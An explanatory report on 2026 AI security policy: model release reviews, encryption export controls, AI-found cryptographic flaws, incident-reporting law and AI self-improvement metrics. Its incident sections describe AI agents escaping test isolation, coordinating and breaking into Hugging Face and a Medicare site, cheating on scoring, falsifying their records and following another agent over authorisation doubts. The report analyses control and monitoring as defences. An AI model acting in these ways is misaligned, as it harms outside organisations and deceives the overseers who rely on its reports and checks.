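The proposal was partly meant to improve on a reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. An official coordinator would also face Ball's problem. If the NSA is among the defenders, it learns about a new attack method before the public does, so the scheme would need a rule on whether agencies may use what they receive for their own operations.

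### When encryption counted as a weapon

Governments can also try to stop dangerous knowledge from leaving the country. For much of the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence. In practice, companies could easily get permission only for weak versions, typically with keys of 40 bits.

A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion. The NSA could try them all, and before long other people could too. Netscape, an early browser company, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and gave foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the foreign version in eight days using borrowed computers.

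Strong encryption spread outside the United States despite export restrictions. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread over the internet in 1991, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Supporters printed PGP's code in books, which anyone could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned one back into a computer. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that its source code was protected speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government dropped most of the restrictions.

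The export controls of the 1990s slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which helped American spies for a few years. The controls were meant to weaken foreigners' security, but they also put Americans shopping online at risk long after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick some modern browsers into using it.

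### Intrusion software and the researchers it caught

About forty countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they added to these controls tools for *intrusion software*, meaning software that gets past a device's protections to take data or change what the device does. They were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents.

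The drafters tried to spare security researchers. They left intrusion software itself uncontrolled and covered only the systems for creating, delivering and operating it, plus the technical knowledge for developing it. But a good vulnerability report explains how to exploit the flaw, which is much the same knowledge. American rules also treat giving controlled knowledge to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an engineer in California might have needed a licence to explain a bug to a foreign colleague in the same office.

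When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the export controls on attack tools in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty over Japan's version of the rules. The contest paid researchers for exploits and passed the details to the makers of the affected products, so at least in this case the controls directly reduced the number of flaws that got fixed.

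The Commerce Department abandoned its draft rule on intrusion software, and the US went back to renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement's text, with Katie Moussouris among its advisers. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and the response to break-ins. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Spyware companies kept selling in the meantime. The best known, NSO Group, is in Israel, which doesn't belong to the arrangement but has its own export controls. Israel's defence ministry had approved the company's sales.

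Export controls may still work for AI despite these two cases. PGP was a small file that anyone could copy, whereas a developer can easily switch off a frontier model that runs on its own computers. The intrusion-software case is more applicable to AI. A control that describes a technique will also restrict defenders who use that technique, unless it exempts them from the start.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

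The White House was already influencing who got Mythos Preview before June 2026. According to Ball, Anthropic asked to give the model to somewhat more infrastructure companies, and officials refused without any formal process or particular legal authority. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promised a more orderly process. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, then design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. The government could examine a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

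Events moved faster than the framework.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted defenders |
| 12 June | Anthropic takes both models offline to comply with a government directive |
| 26 June | The government lets a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers |
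| 1 July | Anthropic's models are generally available again on their earlier terms |

The Commerce Department, which took over regulation of most encryption exports from the State Department in 1996, used export controls against Anthropic. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the department's directive barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone, including American defenders, presumably because an online service can't easily tell which of its users are American.

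The government imposed the ban after an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and told reporters that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw "any factual basis for this action". The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". Some people suspected that the administration was continuing a feud with Anthropic, which had wanted limits on how the military used Claude (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*). Outsiders can't test that because the government hasn't published the evidence it relied on.

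The government let defenders use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5, the version with safeguards, stayed offline, which puzzled some critics. But if a jailbreak can remove the safeguards, a few vetted companies with a dangerous model may be less of a risk than millions of strangers with a safer one. Stamos and others disputed whether this jailbreak could remove them.

The policy affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At the administration's request, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government approved. The company wrote that it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default" and that it expected wider release within weeks.

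### Whether this is licensing

In a licensing system, a company needs permission before it can sell something. The executive order disclaims any such requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that one exists in practice.

Review is voluntary on paper, but some argue that after 12 June any sensible developer will submit its model and wait for approval, even if officials never say it has to. The government has shown that it can take a model off the market three days after launch, at great cost to the company and its customers, and no developer will want to run that risk. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, predicted this when Trump signed the order, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) took the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. Lee's *The US now has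 a de facto model licensing system* (2026) reached the same view after the restriction spread from Anthropic to OpenAI.

This system lacks some features of ordinary licensing, such as a published standard, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that there was "No law. No process. No oversight" as appointees chose company by company who got access.

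More of the government's review of AI models may happen in secret than in public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. If so, the critics are right about the substance, though the system doesn't stop every model, since OpenAI could still release GPT-6 Astra to the public in September.

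Many of these critics still want the government to have some power over releases. According to Transformer, Anthropic itself had argued that officials should be able to block unsafe ones. The main reason, given by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), is that Anthropic held back Mythos by choice, and nothing would reliably make the next developer do the same. Companies also write their own safety frameworks and judge their own compliance. ARI cites an allegation that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards that the company's own High rating for cybersecurity required.

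ARI wants independent review before release, based on a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Energy and aviation companies have long had to produce safety cases. A developer would have to say, for example, that its classifiers will stop criminals from getting exploits, show the test results, and state what would make the conclusion wrong. ARI concedes that such a review does nothing about models that leak or that other companies copy.

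Ball proposes a more specific plan for models' hacking abilities. Government experts would set a danger threshold, never lower than the ability of the best open-weight model anywhere, and raise it whenever a better one appeared. They would test each new model with no safeguards, then with only its trained refusals, and then with all its safeguards on. A model below the threshold could be sold immediately. This minimum accounts for how quickly open models catch up, but it also means that the release of one foreign open-weight model could suddenly end a restriction.

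Finding a competent reviewer is harder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, had a budget below $10 million in May, and Congress had never formally authorised it. VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the strongest models thoroughly, but the NSA also has the strongest reason to keep them for itself. Ball proposes that the government license private organisations to check developers' safety claims. He discloses that he is affiliated with Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on legislation for such bodies. These organisations would also depend on their funders, but unlike the NSA, they would have no use for a stock of exploits.

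### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

The government next intervened over research results. A finding about encryption can be harder to contain than an AI model, because a person can memorize it and leave with it.

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key even though a stranger may be listening. They rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA depends on the difficulty of finding the two large primes that produce a given product, and elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST published *post-quantum* standards in 2024 that rest on other mathematics. Most organisations expected to spend years moving to them.

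AI is now good enough at mathematics to search for weaknesses in cryptographic systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two findings made with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The other was a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was ideal because the world was still choosing its new systems and could drop the weak ones before relying on them.

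Anthropic and OpenAI then made discoveries that they did not publish. On 2 December the NSA and two other US offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone else to do the same.

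Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI gave a little more detail in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always been there, but the post-quantum standards did not have them. The companies had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years early. VandeHei reports that the labs have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

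So far this resembles coordinated disclosure. The finders reported privately, a fix exists, and the public got a warning that didn't explain the method. But encryption takes longer to replace than a clinic's booking program, because both ends of every connection have to change. New encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Only secrecy about the weakness still protects those messages, and it will stop working once an adversary finds the same weakness.

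The secrecy has also been imperfect. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance listed encryption methods to find and remove, including some that websites commonly use. Outsiders used the list to guess what had been discovered, much as attackers study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Soghoian (2026) collects their guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption code, inferred from the list that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are impractical to carry out. Neither the companies nor the government had confirmed any of this by 7 December.

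Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, thinks this partial disclosure creates risks of its own. NIST's only statement named no algorithms, and he understands that experts who know more have promised to keep quiet. Organisations that can't tell which systems are at risk may replace everything in a panic, and a rushed upgrade can disable an important system. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, it had been relying on no one else finding them, as it once did with EternalBlue.

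### Whether to slow the research

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from three days later, which said that Google had paused too. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

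Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for researchers doing sensitive code-breaking work with AI and give the agency a first look at any significant finding. The rules would also limit what commercial AI users could do to find weaknesses in encryption. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention a pause but said they were strengthening safeguards against models helping to develop new attacks. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA on 8 December disputed the reports that it had requested a pause. These accounts don't fit together well, perhaps partly because they differ on what counts as a pause.

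Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, made the best-known argument against slowing down. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports being careful about disclosing a dangerous finding, since defenders may need time, but objects to slowing discovery. People trust an encryption system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause in America wouldn't keep them from its adversaries. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

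Secret techniques can be rediscovered, but they can also stay secret for years. In 1974, IBM researchers found a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM used it to strengthen the cipher it was designing and kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the same method about sixteen years later. A similar secret seems unlikely to last that long today, when two companies have just found weaknesses separately within months of each other.

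VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' work, a worry that Goldwasser's argument doesn't fully answer. An adversary who would need two years to find an attack alone could have it in a day if an American company had already developed it and stored it badly. The risk from theft therefore depends heavily on how far the research has gone.

A blanket pause seems a poor response because it treats two kinds of work alike. Once researchers know that an old system is weak enough to need replacing, turning the weakness into a working attack mostly helps attackers. A working attack would give defenders a better idea of how long they have, but they already know they should hurry. Testing the replacements, however, can help defenders. On 30 November Anthropic published new results on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards, and Goldwasser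 judged that they posed no practical threat to systems in use. If a future result did, defenders would need to know before moving the world's banks and hospitals onto the new system.

The proposed clearances could also restrict this second kind of work, depending on how the NSA defines "sensitive". The US government normally gives clearances only to citizens, and AI companies and mathematics departments employ many foreigners. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that both industry and independent experts think such controls would harm national security. The government might also struggle to impose them on unwilling researchers, because American courts rarely let it ban publication in advance. Since June, though, AI companies have known that the government can pressure them in other ways without going to court first.

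## Incident reporting and safeguards against insiders

Vetting, export controls and release reviews aim to keep dangerous tools away from the wrong people. Security teams also prepare for intruders who get in anyway and for harm done by insiders. AI developers needed both kinds of preparation in 2026, when several of their models broke into other organisations' computers without being asked to.

### How security teams handle a break-in

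Suppose a thief had found the missing check in the clinics' booking software before the patient did and started copying records. The company would first have to notice the theft. A monitoring program might flag an account that had opened 4,000 records in an hour, and an engineer would then decide whether this was an attack or a fault.

Next, the team contains the attack. It disables the account, takes the records page offline and changes any passwords the thief could have seen. It should copy the logs first, because rebuilding a computer can destroy evidence of the attack. The company then notifies the clinics and any authorities the law requires, often before it knows how much the thief took, since a full investigation may take weeks. Many companies later publish an account of the incident so that others can avoid the same mistake.

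OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and the company responded within days. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, brought in outside specialists and told law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model was behind the attack or whether customers' data was affected, but it advised users to replace their access tokens.

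### What breach laws require

Most breach-notification laws cover personal data. In the European Union, an organisation that learns of a breach has 72 hours to tell its data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. California gives companies 30 days to tell residents. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

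Australia allows 30 days just to assess a suspected breach, and even that can be too short. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, found in 2023 that it was not finishing its assessments in time, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

These laws mostly put the duty to report on whoever held the data, since intruders aren't expected to report themselves. But when the intruder is a company's AI model, the company may have a detailed record of the break-in while the victim has noticed nothing. A law for such incidents would need to put a duty to report on the company whose model broke in.

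### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents meant to be isolated got onto the internet, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and ended after Hugging Face's team cut off network access. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. On 20 July it connected this activity to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

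OpenAI took too long to find out, though it acted quickly once it knew. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The company had already missed several warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw in late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to discover that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. But the leaders of the response did not understand why the agents' communication mattered, and hacking tests resumed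 on 7 July, two days before the attack began.

The responders had treated the problem as a software fault and repaired it, but the agents' behaviour also needed attention. OpenAI has since written rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who has to respond and who may stop or restart a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that for the most severe alerts, responders have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This seems a real improvement, because staff would now need a reason to continue a test, whereas in June they needed one to stop it. The improvement depends on the system rating such an alert as severe, though.

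### What METR could and couldn't investigate

OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. About 1,200 agents had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

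The investigation by Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their answers pass as honest work. OpenAI's first statement (2026) had described the models as trying to steal the test's solutions, but the investigation found that they already had a way to produce the answers. Guarding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive.

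OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes, so the public has only the company's account of why the early warnings didn't stop the tests. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read it.

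A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can demand evidence and decide for itself what to look into. METR's investigators had to consider whether a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting them, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

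### Incidents that took longer to find

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) follows the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in dating the breach to 18 July. But *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) places it in June, and documents later tabled in parliament give the exact day.

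Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses those documents to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of old tests and training runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address for tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent it. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and called both the delay and the way OpenAI reported it unacceptable.

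OpenAI reported the break-in through the channel normally used for reporting flaws. An outside researcher who finds a flaw may have no better contact, but a company whose own agent has entered a government system can telephone someone. OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach. Its records first show that it knew of the breach after 54 days, and the remaining 29 days of delay are harder to excuse.

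After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its old records and found incidents of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic released on 30 July, describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to the headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

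A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, in which Claude got around access restrictions, ran commands on a server or submitted a form on real websites when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal tests. It did not name the organisations, both at their request and because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems.

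| Incident in 2026 | Event | Developer detected it | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
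| Anthropic's milder cases | Before 9 October | Before 9 October | By 9 October | 9 October |

### Reporting duties for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

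The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents tried to disguise their cheating, so lawyers could argue over whether it counts. The Medicare breach almost certainly doesn't.

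The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, adds deadlines and expressly includes cyberattacks involving a model. The code's wording covers the 2026 incidents better than California's definition does. But the Act exempts models used only for research before they go on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the Hugging Face attack, though it did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part.

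| Rule | What the organisation must report | First deadline after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | A breach of personal data | 72 hours, to the regulator |
| California's breach law | Theft of residents' personal data | 30 days, to the residents |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, to the state, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| EU code of practice for AI | A model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days, to EU and national authorities |
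| EU code of practice for AI | A model's involvement in serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days, to EU and national authorities |

If the EU's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, more than three weeks before it wrote to Australia. But that report would have gone to officials in Europe. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model has broken into.

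All these deadlines also start at discovery, so a developer that doesn't search its records has nothing to report. Anthropic voluntarily searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, which led to embarrassing headlines. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the limit for AI incidents to 72 hours, but a duty to search would probably have helped Services Australia more. METR has proposed something close to such a duty. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

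### Neglected precautions or misaligned models

Many security practitioners blame the incidents on companies that skipped basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers blame the models, which pursued aims their developers did not intend. These researchers expect the problem to get worse as models learn to hide their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept part of each view. The two computer scientists are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, whose effects society can manage much as it has managed the effects of earlier technologies.

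Good evidence supports the first view. OpenAI had missed warnings and was not running its monitors for the models' written reasoning on these tests. In Anthropic's four break-ins, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. A human tester who believed the same thing might have attacked the same systems.

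The Medicare case is harder to explain that way, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. At Hugging Face, too, some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI traced some of this behavior to training. Attempts to cheat by probing the computers around a task had become more common during one training run, and the training had then rewarded those attempts.

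Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also agree with the safety researchers that the problem is urgent and that nobody has a complete solution, but they would spend extra money on *control* (limiting and monitoring what a model can do, whatever its aims) before alignment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and civil liability need not depend on intent. Australia's inquiry is considering whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, which may be difficult because hacking offences usually require intent and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the breach.

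OpenAI's later tests partly support their preference for control. The company found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch the next one. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its public models. Instructions change what a model tries to do as well as what it can do, so this result doesn't clearly favour control. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

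Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to risks during development. They are still somewhat reassured that these agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

Services Australia noticed nothing for almost three months, though, and nobody can count the incidents that no one has found.

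### Limiting what insiders can do

Control resembles the precautions that companies take against their own staff. A clinic's receptionist, for example, can see appointments but not doctors' notes. Under this principle, which security teams call *least privilege*, each person gets only the access the job requires, so a dishonest or careless employee can do less damage.

*Separation of duties* means nobody can complete a risky action alone. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after it let Nick Leeson both trade in Singapore and run the office that recorded his trades, which allowed him to hide losses of more than £800 million. Companies also keep logs of who did what, preferably where the people they record can't edit them.

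OpenAI was weak on all of these in its test environment. Many test runs shared one login to an internal service, which makes it harder to limit each agent's access or tell afterwards which agent did what. OpenAI recommends that customers have a second model review risky actions, but it did not do so in these tests. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

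The company has since removed the shared login, tightened network access and extended its monitoring. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or trial-and-error training.

### Whether a model is like an employee

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has compared AI models with insiders. The comparison works well for permissions and logs, which limit damage whether an insider is malicious, careless or confused, but less well for deterrence. Most employees who could steal from their employer don't, partly because they could lose their jobs or go to prison, whereas a model has no salary or reputation to lose. Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but the agents at Hugging Face responded to the prospect of a failing grade by trying to hide their cheating.

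Dismissing a model is also more complicated than dismissing an employee, who might leave a stolen password behind but would rarely have hundreds of colleagues ready to use it. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff believed they had shut down everything running on the family of models behind the attack. They then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. On 19 July, agents using a different model had found material that the earlier agents left behind and used it to regain access to an internal service.

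Copies cause the most trouble for separation of duties. If two independent reviewers each wrongly approve 1 in 100 harmful requests, both will approve about 1 in 10,000. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, the rate stays close to 1 in 100. Copies don't always agree, as the agents who refused to join the attack showed, but they can persuade each other. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because an action looked unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. The second agent had no more authority than the first, so a company needs to ensure that approval comes from a person or from a separate system that the agents can't influence.

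In other ways, models are easier to supervise than people. An employer can't read an employee's thoughts, search everything he has done at work or test copies of him with the same temptation a thousand times. Developers can do rough versions of all three with a model, though its written reasoning may leave things out and it may behave differently if it recognises a test. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) notes that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests.

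Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of that model, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using it under monitoring. Verma and Tkeshelashvili therefore want developers to rely less on tests before deployment and more on live monitoring, incident handling and repeated decisions about whether a model may keep its access. Employers similarly renew security clearances every few years, but a model would need review much more often, since OpenAI's agents went from running their first commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to controlling parts of several clusters in under 13 hours.

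That speed is also a problem for any safeguard that relies on a person to stop the model. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but saw no need to, and during the attack they did not know it was happening. The company wants its systems to eventually shut down severe cases automatically.

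## AI self-improvement and the evidence for it

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill. Other OpenAI agents help the company's researchers, and some of that research goes into building the next model. This is AI self-improvement. In *recursive* self-improvement, each AI system designs and builds a more capable successor.

### From coding tool to self-built successor

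To improve a model, researchers think of a change, write code to test it, run an experiment, study the result and decide whether to include the change in the next big training run. AI can help with every step. If it helps them find a way to train 10 percent more efficiently, the company gets a better model from the same chips and staff. That model then helps with the next round of research, probably more than the previous one did.

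Suppose a researcher wants models to use less memory during training. If AI is just a tool, she has the idea herself, asks a model for the code and checks it. If AI runs most of the research, she sets the goal, and agents try fifty changes overnight and report the three that worked. She still decides which to adopt. In full recursive self-improvement, the system sets this goal itself and trains a successor, which then starts building the next model.

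People also use "self-improvement" for much more limited changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists several uses, including a model revising its own answer, a model training on text it has written, and an agent rewriting its own code. A model that revises an answer may be no better at the next question. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) says that most research agents improve what they produce, such as a training program, without making the research process itself more efficient. According to the paper, it is unclear how well existing self-improving systems could make frontier research more efficient.

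### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed public figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this last figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

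In March, the company also asked 130 employees on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Other evidence comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing checks for correctness. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

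Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, since the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started from the same code. It shows a very large gain in the specific skill of improving a program when the goal is fixed and success can be measured by running time.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos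 Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

These figures overstate how good the models' suggestions are, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human researcher had erred. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both rates held in general, Mythos Preview's suggestions would be better than the researchers' overall only if researchers erred in more than two thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is still evidence that the models' judgement is improving, though an AI judge may favour suggestions that resemble its own.

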